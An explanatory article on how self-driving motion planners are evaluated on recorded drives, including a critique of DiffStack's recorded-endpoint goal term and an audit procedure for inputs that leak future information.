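# Driving planners tested with knowledge of the future: goal terms, oracle baselines and fair comparison

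## How planners are scored against recorded drives

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses where the car will go over the next few seconds. Its input comes from perception, which detects and tracks other road users, and often from prediction, which forecasts their movements. Testing a new planner on public roads is slow and dangerous, so researchers mostly use recordings of human driving. They pick a moment in a recorded drive, give the planner the information the car had at that moment, and score the plan it produces.

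The recording also contains what happened after the moment of planning, called the logged future. A test needs some of it to score the planner. In some set-ups the planner is also given part of it, and so plans with knowledge that no car on the road could have.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how road users depend on one another with a car that waits for a pedestrian to cross fully before it turns. A simpler version of this scene shows how a planner is scored against a recorded drive. The ego, the vehicle whose planner is under test, drives at 8 m/s down a straight street. A crosswalk begins 20 m ahead, and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. In the recording, the human driver braked gently at 2 m/s², covered 15 m in three seconds, and stopped a second later, 4 m short of the crosswalk.

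### What a planner receives and returns

A planner typically receives the ego vehicle's state (position, speed, acceleration), a map of lanes and crosswalks, a route, and a list of tracked road users with their positions and velocities. It returns a trajectory, which is a sequence of future positions and headings up to a fixed planning horizon. For example, in nuPlan, a large benchmark of human driving from four cities, the planner gets two seconds of past observations, a goal position and a chain of road segments to follow, and must return an eight-second trajectory, according to *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues. End-to-end planners start from raw camera images or laser scans (lidar) instead of a list of tracked objects.

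### The planning cost

Engineers have long treated planning as an optimisation problem, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recount: write down a cost that is low for good driving, then search for the trajectory that minimises it. A generic planning cost for a trajectory τ looks like this:

$$J(\tau) = w_{col}\,C(\tau) + w_{goal}\,\lVert p_T - g \rVert^2 + w_{lane}\sum_t d_t^2 + w_{eff}\sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

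Here C(τ) is a collision penalty, computed using the forecast positions of other road users. The goal term penalises the distance between the ego's position at the end of the horizon, p_T, and a target position g. The lane term sums squared distances d_t from the lane centre, and the effort term sums squared control inputs u_t, such as braking and steering. The weights w, which have to be chosen, determine how much each penalty counts relative to the others.

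Suppose the horizon is three seconds, a predicted collision adds a penalty of 1,000, every other weight is 1, and the effort term adds the squared acceleration once per second. The goal is 24 m ahead, where the ego would end up if it kept its speed. Three candidate trajectories at the crosswalk then compare as follows.

| Candidate | Position after 3 s | Collision | Goal | Lane | Effort | Total |
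|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 24 m | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 15 m | 0 | 81 | 0 | 12 | 93 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 8 m | 0 | 256 | 0 | 32 | 288 |

The planner picks gentle braking, as the human did, but this result depends on the forecast. If the prediction module predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the 1,000 disappears from the top row and keeping speed has no penalty. The goal term favours moving forward in both cases, and only the collision term counts against it.

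Real planners of this type differ in how they generate candidates and combine the terms. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a planner built around PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). PDM-Closed builds 15 candidates from five target speeds and three lateral positions. It predicts that other road users will keep a constant velocity, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and chooses the one with the highest score. Higher scores are better here, whereas the formula above minimises a cost, and an at-fault collision with a moving road user multiplies the score by zero. If even the best candidate leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

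The formula leaves open where g comes from. It can come from a navigation route, a rule such as "where the ego would be at the speed limit", or the recording itself. Because the recording can supply g, the goal term matters a good deal in DiffStack, a trainable driving system with a cost function of roughly this form.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares each plan with what the human driver did, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. The usual measures are displacement errors, the distances between planned and recorded positions, averaged over the horizon or taken at its end. At the crosswalk, the recorded driver had travelled 15 m after three seconds. The hard-braking candidate ends 7 m short of that point, and the candidate that hits the pedestrian ends 9 m beyond it, so their final displacement errors are nearly equally bad. nuPlan's open-loop score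 counts an error above 6 m at three seconds as a miss, so it would count both plans as misses and add no penalty for hitting the pedestrian.

In a closed-loop test, the ego follows the planned trajectory and the planner must replan from wherever the ego ends up, so small errors, such as drifting slightly off the lane centre, accumulate. nuPlan runs each test for 15 seconds. A simulated controller turns each trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model then moves the ego. The score depends on collisions, leaving the road, driving direction, progress, speed limits, safety margins and comfort.

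Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. On nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues compared the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a decades-old car-following rule, with PDM-Open, a small neural network that sees only the ego's recent motion and the centreline of its route. IDM scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 76 in closed loop with replayed traffic, while PDM-Open scored 86 in open loop and 50 in closed loop. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which ruined its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open forecast the human's lane correctly, then extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its normal value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

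Part of the explanation is that an open-loop test presents only situations the human driver got into. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, and that closed-loop scores are also flawed because they depend on details of the controller and simulator. Open-loop results still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work at the self-driving company Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of models. The relationship did not hold across different architectures, which most benchmark tables are meant to compare.

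### Replayed and reactive traffic

A closed-loop test also needs a rule for how other road users move. The simplest is replay, in which every other car and pedestrian follows its recorded path at its recorded times. Suppose a second car was following the ego toward the crosswalk, and the planner under test brakes harder than the human did. The replayed car still follows its recorded timing and hits the ego from behind.

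Replayed traffic often causes collisions that are not the planner's fault. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four end-to-end planners through the same 656 episodes with replayed and with reactive traffic. Such collisions occurred in 195 episodes with replayed traffic, 98% of them rear-end crashes, and in 9 with reactive traffic. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, which is within statistical noise. The planners' ranking stayed the same, so replay distorted the reasons for failure more than the ranking, at least among these four.

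Reactive traffic usually means cars that obey the IDM rule and brake for whatever is in front of them. In nuPlan these cars follow lane centrelines. Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, Karnchanachari and colleagues replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. At our crosswalk, the car behind would therefore brake for the ego, but the pedestrian would step out at the recorded time whatever the ego did. Li and colleagues instead simulate pedestrians who decide when to enter the road based on factors including the gap to the nearest car, the time already spent waiting and whether there is a marked crosswalk. Most of the model's coefficients were fitted to recorded crossings. When the ego yielded, the simulated pedestrians crossed earlier in 92% of cases.

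Replay has some advantages over reactive traffic. It is reproducible, and it avoids mixing the quality of the ego's plan with the quality of the traffic model, which is why *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive agents but tests with replay. Simple reactive traffic can also bias the results. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that an IDM planner may have an unfair advantage among cars that drive by nearly the same rule. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces those cars with learned ones, on the grounds that IDM traffic lacks variety and human-like decisions. Any of these traffic models may still differ too much from real drivers, and Li and colleagues do not test theirs for this.

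### The main benchmarks

A handful of datasets and simulators account for most published results.

nuScenes, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, introduced, contains 1,000 annotated scenes of 20 seconds with camera, radar and lidar data. It was a perception dataset first, and planning researchers later adopted it for open-loop tests.

nuPlan has 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and comes with the simulator described above.

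*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that falls between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real sensor data once and outputs a four-second trajectory that it cannot revise. The benchmark then simulates that trajectory against replayed traffic and grades it with a rule-based score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS).

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 20-second scenes from six US cities, chosen for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns. The Waymax simulator (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) runs these scenes, and other cars can either replay the log or follow their logged paths at speeds adjusted by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

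CARLA is a simulator that uses computer-generated streets and is not based on recorded human drives. Bench2Drive adds 220 routes to CARLA, each with one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving.

### Privileged information and oracles

Privileged information is anything a planner receives in a test that it would not have on the road. *Privileged to Predicted* (2023) uses the term for any ground-truth information relevant to driving, which includes much more than knowledge of the future. If a pedestrian at the crosswalk is hidden behind a parked van, her exact position is privileged information about the present, and the fact that she will step out in one second is privileged information about the future. An oracle is a planner, or a program that selects among plans,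 with access to the logged future or to the true score. A realisable planner uses only the information available when it makes its decision.

Researchers have good reasons to use privileged information, such as studying a single module. Planners in nuPlan work from near-perfect object tracks, so a bad plan comes from the planner rather than from a missed detection. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested how much this helps by adding noise to the tracks, scaled to the errors of a live perception system. The closed-loop score of one learned planner fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

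Another use is to train a teacher. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent with access to the true layout of a CARLA town, including every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light. This agent then taught a second, which received only a forward camera image, its speed and a command such as "turn left". The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. Chen and colleagues also call the teacher an oracle, though it receives only the current state as input. Its training labels were an expert driver's future positions, as is usual in imitation learning. The future is a legitimate training label, but it causes problems as an input at test time.

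Privileged planners also provide an upper bound for scoring other planners. NAVSIM grades a planner's progress against an estimate of how much was safely possible in the scene, which it gets by running PDM-Closed on ground-truth data. PDM-Closed's internal score copies most of nuPlan's closed-loop rules but omits the one that requires at least 20% of the human driver's progress, because no planner can evaluate that rule without knowing what the human did next.

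### Goodhart's law and data leakage

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A driving score is a proxy for good driving. It may match driving quality well for the planners that existed when it was designed, but searching for high scores will also turn up planners that score well and drive badly.

A planner can raise its Bench2Drive comfort score by standing still. The score cuts a drive into one-second segments and counts the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits. A stationary car passes every segment, so an ego that stopped at our crosswalk and never moved again would keep raising its score. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent standing still. So far the score is only a flawed proxy. Goodhart's law would apply if developers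 trained a planner to raise it and the planner learned to park. Training on benchmark scores is now common, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists PDMS among the scores used directly as rewards.

Data leakage is a different fault, in which the test inputs contain part of the answer. It can make a score misleading even if nobody has optimised against that score. Most planners tested on nuScenes receive a direction command (left, straight or right) that comes from the endpoint of the human's recorded trajectory, as *NAVSIM* points out. They are then scored on their displacement from that same trajectory. NAVSIM takes its command from the lane map instead.

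The remedy for leakage is to remove or replace the leaking input and run the test again. If optimising for a score has made it unreliable, this would change nothing, because every input may be legitimate. In that case, it helps to add a second measure of driving quality that was not used in training.

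## A goal term that uses the recorded driver's future position

DiffStack is a research system that predicts how other road users will move, plans a trajectory for the ego vehicle and then refines it. In the published experiments, the goal in its planning cost was the position the recorded driver reached at the end of the three-second planning horizon. This goal is privileged information, because a planner would not have access to the driver's future position in real driving.

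*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about prediction. Standard training penalises the distance between forecast and actual positions, so an error about a faraway car counts as much as an equal error about a jaywalker just ahead. *DiffStack* instead trains the predictor partly on the cost of the plans its forecasts lead to. Its planner and controller are differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in a forecast would change the cost of the final plan.

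### The planner and its cost

The predictor, a neural network named Trajectron++, receives four seconds of past movement and returns possible trajectories with their probabilities. The planner then builds candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. For each lane it considers, it combines eight accelerations, from −3 to 2 m/s², with three lateral positions half a metre apart, and fits a smooth curve to each end state. It discards curves that the vehicle could not drive and picks the candidate with the lowest cost. A controller then adjusts this trajectory to lower the same cost further.

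The cost has five terms, with default weights that Karkus and colleagues chose by hand:

$$C = 5.0\,C_{coll} + 0.5\,\lVert p_T - g \rVert^2 + 0.3\,C_{lat} + 0.3\,C_{head} + 1.0\,C_{eff}$$

The goal term, the lane term C_lat and the effort term C_eff work as in the generic planning cost shown earlier. C_head adds a squared penalty for pointing away from the lane's direction.

For every road user and time step, the collision term adds a bell-shaped function of the distance to the ego, which is highest at zero distance. If the predictor gives several possible trajectories for a road user, the planner averages the squared distances before applying this function. A car that is equally likely to be at the ego's position or 10 m away is therefore treated as if it were about 7 m away.

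This term is also bounded. If the bell peaks at 1, as such functions usually do, one road user can add at most 5 at each of the six half-second steps, or 30 in total. The goal term exceeds 30 once the ego ends more than about 8 m from the goal, and it keeps growing with distance.

### Where the recording enters

Karkus and colleagues write in an appendix on the cost function that they choose the goal "to match the 'ground-truth' ego trajectory in the dataset". The term compares this goal with the ego's position after three seconds, so the planner is effectively given the human driver's position at that time.

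Karkus and colleagues grade open-loop plans with a "hindsight cost". It has the same weights and goal as the planning cost, but uses the true movements of other road users instead of the forecasts. A plan therefore scores well partly by ending at the goal position that the planner received as an input.

The goal also limits which candidates exist. The planner considers only lanes that pass within 4.5 m of the goal and point within 90 degrees of the recorded driver's heading there. If the driver turned right at a junction, the lanes that go straight on are soon too far away, so no candidate follows them. Neighbouring lanes usually remain, since a lane is typically 3 to 4 m wide. Setting the goal weight to zero would not remove this filter. Karkus and colleagues also skip scenes in which the planner has fewer than two candidates, so the recorded endpoint affects which scenes are tested.

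In the open-loop tests, DiffStack predicts only the movements of the vehicle closest to the ego. The planner also uses the true future movements of all other vehicles and pedestrians, taken from the recording.

The closed-loop tests last 10 seconds and use replayed traffic. The planner ignores every road user except the one it predicts. At every step, the simulator updates the goal and lane inputs from the recorded ego trajectory. The planner replans every half second, so it receives about 20 goals per run along the human's recorded path. If the ego falls behind for no good reason, the next goal pulls it forward again.

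### How the goal hides a prediction error

In another version of the crosswalk example, the ego is driving at 10 m/s and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 20 m ahead. If she steps out, the human driver brakes and stops at 15 m after three seconds, whereas if she waits, the driver keeps going and reaches 30 m in that time. In the recording she stepped out, but the predictor forecasts that she will wait.

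In this example, the planner has two candidates, stopping at 15 m and continuing to 30 m. The weights for goal and effort are DiffStack's, and the penalty of 1,000 for a predicted collision is from the earlier crosswalk table. Stopping takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², which adds an effort penalty of 66.7 over six half-second steps. The true-endpoint goal is at 15 m, so continuing adds a goal penalty of 0.5 × 15² = 112.5. A goal based on the route and the current speed would be at 30 m, and stopping would then add the 112.5 goal penalty to its effort penalty.

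| Goal | Forecast | Cost of stopping | Cost of continuing | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m, recorded endpoint | She waits (wrong) | 66.7 | 112.5 | Stop |
| 15 m, recorded endpoint | She steps out (right) | 66.7 | 1,112.5 | Stop |
| 30 m, route and speed | She waits (wrong) | 179.2 | 0 | Continue |
| 30 m, route and speed | She steps out (right) | 179.2 | 1,000 | Stop |

The human driver stopped because the pedestrian stepped out, so the recorded endpoint contains information about what she did. With that endpoint as its goal, the planner stops whether the forecast is good or bad, and both predictors get the same score. With the 30 m goal, the bad forecast sends the ego into the crosswalk, and the test exposes the error.

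This also affects training. Part of DiffStack's training works through the final plan and corrects a forecast when the forecast makes the plan worse. In the top two rows, the plan has the same cost under either forecast, so this part of training has little to correct.

DiffStack's full set of candidates weakens the effect because it includes gentler braking. On a straight lane, with the recorded goal and the wrong forecast, the lowest-cost candidate brakes at 2 m/s² and ends at 21 m, with a cost of 42. The goal term shortens the plan by 9 m even though the forecast gives no reason to slow down, but the ego still reaches the crosswalk. The balance between the goal and effort weights determines how much of the error the goal hides.

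Using DiffStack's own collision term would change the bottom row of the table. That term is capped at 30, far below 179.2, so with a 30 m goal and the default weights, the planner would continue even if the forecast were right. In a scene like this one, DiffStack brakes mainly because its goal lies short of the crosswalk. Anyone who replaced the goal would also have to retune the weights.

The example also leaves out that DiffStack's planner has the true movements of pedestrians in open loop. The uncertain road user would therefore have to be the nearest vehicle, such as a car that may or may not pull out.

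### Results with the recorded goal

Karkus and colleagues ran their open-loop tests on nuScenes and compared several ways of training the predictor, keeping the planner, controller and goal the same. They report hindsight cost relative to a version that ignores the predicted vehicle, averaged over five training runs.

| Predictor | Hindsight cost (×10⁻², lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (predicted vehicle ignored) | 0 |
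| Standard training | −1.61 |
| Errors weighted by distance to the ego | −1.68 |
| Errors weighted by their effect on the planning cost | −1.77 |
| DiffStack | −1.86 |
| True future of the predicted vehicle | −2.25 |

The paper summarises these results with two percentages. DiffStack improves on standard training "by up to 15.5%" (1.86 against 1.61) and reduces the gap to the oracle, the version with the true future, by 39.1%. The gap is 0.64 for standard training (2.25 − 1.61) and 0.39 for DiffStack (2.25 − 1.86), so the 39.1% is correct, but the calculation printed beside it contains an error. It has −1.68, the result for distance weighting, in place of −1.61, and would give 31.6%.

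Both figures are imprecise. The standard errors are 0.05 for standard training and 0.04 for DiffStack, which gives the 39.1% an uncertainty of roughly eight percentage points. The nearest competitor scored −1.77 with a standard error of 0.07, so these runs do not show a clear difference between it and DiffStack.

Every row in the table includes the recorded goal, even the one labelled as having no prediction. Zero on this scale is the cost of a planner that ignores one vehicle but is given the human driver's final position and everyone else's movements. The oracle row adds only the ignored vehicle's future motion.

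In closed loop, the cost relative to the version without prediction was 0.87 for standard training, −4.37 for DiffStack and −6.30 with true futures, again in hundredths. Karkus and colleagues left the goal term out of this score because the goal changes at every step, but the planner still received the goal. The collision part of the cost was nearly the same for standard training (−8.21) and DiffStack (−8.20). DiffStack did better because it stayed closer to the lane and steered and braked less.

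The average distance from the recorded drive also differed by only about 1 cm across all versions. This could be because the simulator keeps refreshing the goal from the recording, or because the predicted vehicle rarely matters in the tested scenes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The same ambiguity appears in the plans' squared distance from the human trajectory. Compared with ignoring the predicted vehicle, standard training raised this error by 0.006 m², DiffStack lowered it by 0.018 m², and true futures lowered it by only 0.028 m². Karkus and colleagues suspect that their cost function is too simple to capture human driving, and that other vehicles rarely affect the plan in ordinary driving. The recorded goal may be another reason, because predictions of other vehicles add less when the planner is already given the human driver's future position.

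### Fitting the weights to human driving

In another experiment, Karkus and colleagues let training adjust the weights of the cost function so that the plans came closer to the human trajectories. They first trained the predictor, then trained for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) with adjustable weights. They fixed the collision weight for safety. They also held the sum of the weights constant and let training adjust a separate overall scale, which rose from 1.00 to 1.10.

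| Term | Weight set by hand | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Goal | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Lane distance | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Lane heading | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The mean squared distance from the human trajectory fell from 0.38 to 0.32 m². This 0.06 m² improvement is about twice what the planner gained from being given the predicted vehicle's true future. About half the weight the effort term lost went to the goal term.

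The fitted weights would change the plan at the crosswalk. With the recorded goal and the wrong forecast, the planner would choose to brake at 3 m/s² instead of 2 and would end at 16.5 m instead of 21 m, short of the crosswalk. That nearly matches what the human driver did, though the forecast is as wrong as before.

Most of this change looks like leakage. The planner receives the last point of the human trajectory as an input, and its score is the distance to that same trajectory, so any fitting procedure would rely more on that input. The fit may also reflect real driving behavior, such as people braking harder than the hand-set effort weight allows. The lane-heading weight rose by 43%, proportionally more than the goal weight. Repeating the fit with a goal that a car could know while driving would show how much of the change remains.

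Goodhart's law would also apply if the fitted weights made the planner drive worse on the road, which could happen. On the road, the planner would need a goal from another source, such as the 30 m goal in the example, and stopping for the pedestrian would then cost 195 instead of 179 before the overall scale is applied. The planner would be pulled more strongly toward a wrong goal, while the collision weight stayed the same relative to that scale. The experiment shows a leaking input and a score that rewards its use, but Karkus and colleagues report no closed-loop test of the fitted weights, so there is no evidence on whether they made driving worse.

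### What the shared goal does to the comparison

The recorded endpoint is a defensible goal for the main experiment, which compared ways of training a predictor. Every version had the same goal, candidates, planner and controller, so any difference between the rows comes from the predictor. The predictor receives only past movements and has no access to the goal. A planner also needs some goal, and using the recorded endpoint keeps mistakes in route planning from obscuring the effect of the forecasts. Karkus and colleagues disclose the choice and, when they discuss the weak imitation results, name "alternative goal definitions" as future work.

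This defence supports the claim that DiffStack's training helps a planner that has the recorded goal, but it does not cover the absolute size of the errors. An error of 0.38 m² corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.6 m from the human trajectory, but this is weak evidence of how closely the same planner would match a human without knowing the endpoint.

The size of the differences is also uncertain. Subtracting one row from another would cancel the recorded goal's influence if the goal helped every predictor equally, but it helps bad predictors more in scenes like the crosswalk. There, the good and bad predictors have the same hindsight cost with the recorded goal. With the 30 m goal, the bad predictor's hindsight cost is 1,000 and the good one's is 179.2.

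The recorded goal can also enlarge a difference in scores, because a plan that is safe but differs from the human's is penalised for missing the recorded endpoint. Karkus and colleagues did not run the comparison with another goal, so the recorded goal may have either widened or narrowed the gap between −1.61 and −1.86.

Comparisons with other papers are even harder. Karkus and colleagues warn that planning scores are not comparable between set-ups in their own ablation study, which removes or changes one component at a time, because the configuration and the rule for rejecting scenes both change. One of those changes was only a shorter time step. A planner from another paper differs much more if it takes its goal from its route and uses forecasts for every road user.

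### Later planners

Several of the same researchers later built planners that depend less on a recorded goal. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) keeps a hand-written cost with a term for reaching a goal, but does not state where the goal comes from. Its candidate trajectories come from lane centrelines and a fixed set of acceleration and steering values. The researchers tested the planner among simulated cars that react to it, and scored it by how often it crashed or left the road and how much area it covered. Ending where the human driver did does not in itself improve these scores.

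Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*, dropped the goal term. Their cost function combines the ego's speed, acceleration and jerk with a collision term and learned features of how the ego relates to other road users. The candidates follow lanes from the map and route at a range of target speeds, which keeps the ego on course without a goal. The recorded drive serves as a training label, from which the planner learns to give a low cost to the candidate closest to what the human did.

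*LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024), a method for adapting planners to new places, such as a country that drives on the left, cites DiffStack but does not use its planner. The paper applies the method to DTPP on nuPlan and to a different model on German highway data. In the second model, described in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (Diehl, Klosek and colleagues, 2023), a neural network predicts likely goal positions for every vehicle from past movements and, where available, a map. In the 2023 paper, removing the goal features raised the final error of the best of five joint predictions from 2.40 to 2.64 m, so a predicted goal can be useful without access to the future at test time.

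*LoRD* also shows that a planner without a recorded goal can still get a misleading open-loop score. Ordinary fine-tuning on Singapore data lowered DTPP's average displacement error there from 3.32 to 2.53 m, but its closed-loop score with replayed traffic fell from 0.740 to 0.667.

DiffStack is still in use. In *Differentiable Dynamics for Autonomous Micro-Mobility Navigation*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced DiffStack's vehicle model with models of bicycles, scooters and motorcycles, and gave priority to the collision and goal terms in the planning cost. They do not say how they set the goal in their open-loop tests. If they kept DiffStack's default, the goal was the recorded endpoint.

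Their scooter results show how strongly a goal term can affect a score. The more detailed of their two vehicle models stayed closer to the recorded path, with an average error of 1.45 m against 1.61 m for the simpler model, but its planning loss was 19% higher. Cai and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the scooter slowing down before it reached the goal. The simpler model reached the goal, although it swerved off the path and had to turn back.

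The recorded goal's influence would be fairly easy to test directly, because NVlabs' *DiffStack* code release includes the processed nuScenes data, trained models and the paper's cost function. A researcher could replace the goal, rebuild the candidates around the new goal, retune the weights and see whether DiffStack's advantage over standard training grows or shrinks.

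## Finding other inputs that reveal the future

DiffStack's recorded goal is easy to find because Karkus and colleagues describe it in an appendix. Other inputs can reveal the future without looking suspicious. A real car has access to a route, turn instructions and the state of traffic lights, but a benchmark's code may have computed these inputs from what happened later in the recording.

### A rule for admissible inputs

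In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues define the test for data leakage as whether the information about the target was legitimately available. For predictions about the future, this becomes a "no time machine" requirement that a model use only what someone could have observed before the outcome. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who found leakage in 17 scientific fields, also count illegitimate inputs as one form of it.

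Overlap between training and test data is another form of leakage. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), which cites Kapoor and Narayanan, examines how geographic overlap inflates the scores of end-to-end planners. An audit of inputs would not find this problem, because it lies in how researchers split the data.

A planner's input is admissible if the car's software could have computed it at the moment of decision, without knowing how the ego vehicle later moved.

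A real car has its destination and route before it sets off, but many datasets do not store them, so researchers reconstruct them from the recorded drive. The reconstruction is harmless if it contains only what a navigation system or map would have supplied: the destination, the roads to follow, the exit to take at each junction and the lanes that lead to that exit. It should not show when the driver reached a given point, where the driver stopped, or which of several suitable lanes the driver chose.

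### The audit

The audit has four steps.

1. List every input, including those that affect the planner indirectly, such as the rules for generating candidates and selecting test scenes. In DiffStack, the recorded endpoint appeared in the goal term, the lane filter and the choice of scenes.
2. Trace each input to the code that computes it, which is often in a data-preparation script and not in the planner. Variable names containing "gt" (ground truth) or "future" are worth checking, as are lines that take the last element of a trajectory and filters that smooth over a window centred on the present.
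3. Delete everything in the recording after the moment of decision and compute the inputs again. Any input that changes or disappears depends on the future.
4. For each of these inputs, decide whether a car could get the same content from another source, such as a map or a navigation system. If it could, use that source. Otherwise, remove the input and retrain the planner.

The third step requires the raw recording and the labelling code. Many datasets include only finished labels, so an auditor has to rely on the documentation. Kaufman and colleagues recommend preventing the problem through data management, with a strict separation between learning and prediction. In a driving dataset, each value could carry the time of the latest sensor reading used to produce it, and the test software could withhold from the planner any value with a time later than the moment of decision.

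The audit covers only the planner's inputs. The test code for *GridDriver* (2026), a planner built on a language model, checks for collisions using the space that other vehicles later occupied. This use of the logged future is legitimate as long as only the scorer has access to it.

### Exact endpoints

The recorded endpoint reveals more about the future than any other input discussed here. It combines a place with a time, so it reveals the driver's average speed as well as the direction. In the earlier crosswalk example, an endpoint at 15 m instead of 30 m was enough for the planner to infer that the pedestrian had stepped out.

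A goal position does not have to be an endpoint of this kind. In nuPlan, as Karnchanachari and colleagues explain, the drivers followed a known route to a predefined destination, for example between hotels and casinos in Las Vegas. A planner can infer little about the next eight seconds from a destination several streets away with no arrival time. An auditor would still want to check that the stored goal is the trip's destination and not the ego's position when the 15-second test scene ends. An auditor would also want to check that the road segments nuPlan supplies, each of which covers all parallel lanes, come from the planned route and continue past the ego's position at the end of the scene.

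In simulators that train cars to reach goals, the goals themselves can reveal the future. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues (2024) trained goal-reaching agents on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. That dataset does not record where the surrounding cars were heading, so their goals have to come from the logged tracks, and the last logged position is the obvious choice. A car that waited at a red light would then have a goal before the junction, while a car that drove on would have one on the far side. The agents would still have to avoid each other, but they would know from their goals whether to cross.

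### Future speed and progress

On a known route, the driver's future speed reveals nearly as much as the endpoint. A planner that knows it should cover 15 m in the next three seconds can find the endpoint by measuring 15 m along its lane. A planner can therefore fairly use a target speed taken from the speed limit, the ego vehicle's current speed or a fixed preference, but not one taken from the next few seconds of the recording.

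Researchers sometimes supply the recorded speed on purpose. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested end-to-end planners on 269 turns in three simulators built from real drives (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey). To see whether planners failed because they entered junctions too fast, they capped the entry speed at the human driver's. The cap fixed 5 of 17 failed turns for their own planner, compared with 1 of 20 for a placebo change. For another planner, DrivoR, it fixed 1 of 7, compared with 1 of 8 for the placebo. These samples are too small to show how much the recorded speed helps, but the experiment is legitimate as a diagnosis. Reporting the capped runs next to ordinary ones in a results table would be a problem.

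The ego's current speed is admissible, since every car can measure it. In a recorded test, though, it also reflects what the human driver has already decided. If the planner decides half a second after the driver began braking for the pedestrian, it can infer from the ego's deceleration that something is wrong, even if it has not detected her.

DrivoR shows how much a planner can depend on its reported speed. It generates 64 candidate trajectories and uses a learned scorer to pick one. Gao and colleagues found that its turn command decided the plan only at low speeds. They took 110 turns that DrivoR had missed and set its reported speed to 2 m/s without changing the car's real speed. DrivoR then took 63 of the turns and completed 33. When they instead raised the reported speed by as much as they had lowered it, DrivoR completed one. In recorded data, the driver has mostly already slowed down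 by the time the car is near a turn. In closed loop, the planner has to slow the car itself, so a closed-loop test exposes a dependence that an audit of inputs would miss.

Past positions are usually allowed as inputs for the same reason as current speed. However, *Is Ego Status All You Need* (Li, 2024) left the recorded past trajectory out of Ego-MLP, a small baseline network, in case it leaked the label.

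### Lanes and routes

A route inferred from the recording can reveal more than the roads the driver intended to take. If it ends where the recording ends, its length shows how far the driver got. If it follows the driver's exact lane, it shows lane changes that the driver may have made because of traffic.

Waymax at least partly avoids both problems. It searches the map for all paths the ego could take from its starting position and marks a path as "on-route" if it follows the same road as the logged drive. Fu and colleagues then extend the route beyond the end of the log with every possible continuation. The planner receives these paths as points on the map, without times.

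The route can still reveal some information about the future. Suppose the ego is approaching a junction with three exits. If the recorded driver crossed it within the eight simulated seconds, the route contains only the exit the driver took. If the driver waited until the recording ended, the route contains all three exits because each is a possible continuation. A planner could therefore infer from the number of exits whether the driver waited. A route chosen before the drive would contain one exit in both cases. Fu and colleagues' results don't show that their planners used this cue, but a sufficiently flexible network could learn it.

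In their experiments, giving the route to a planner trained by imitation reduced the share of scenes in which it left the route from 2.31% to 0.96%. The average distance from the logged drive fell from 2.41 to 2.26 m, and collisions fell from 4.92% to 4.59% of scenes. Most of this improvement could be the ordinary benefit of knowing where to go. One could isolate any leak by running the same test with a single exit chosen at every junction.

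Taking navigation away altogether would not be a fair test, because no planner can work out from the road alone which exit its passengers want. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a planner called garage. One receives three target points, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on its route, and the other comes from an earlier training stage without target points. The pass rate on turns was 7, 19 and 29 percentage points lower without target points on AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, respectively. On HUGSIM, the version without them went straight on or turned the wrong way at 39% of the starts.

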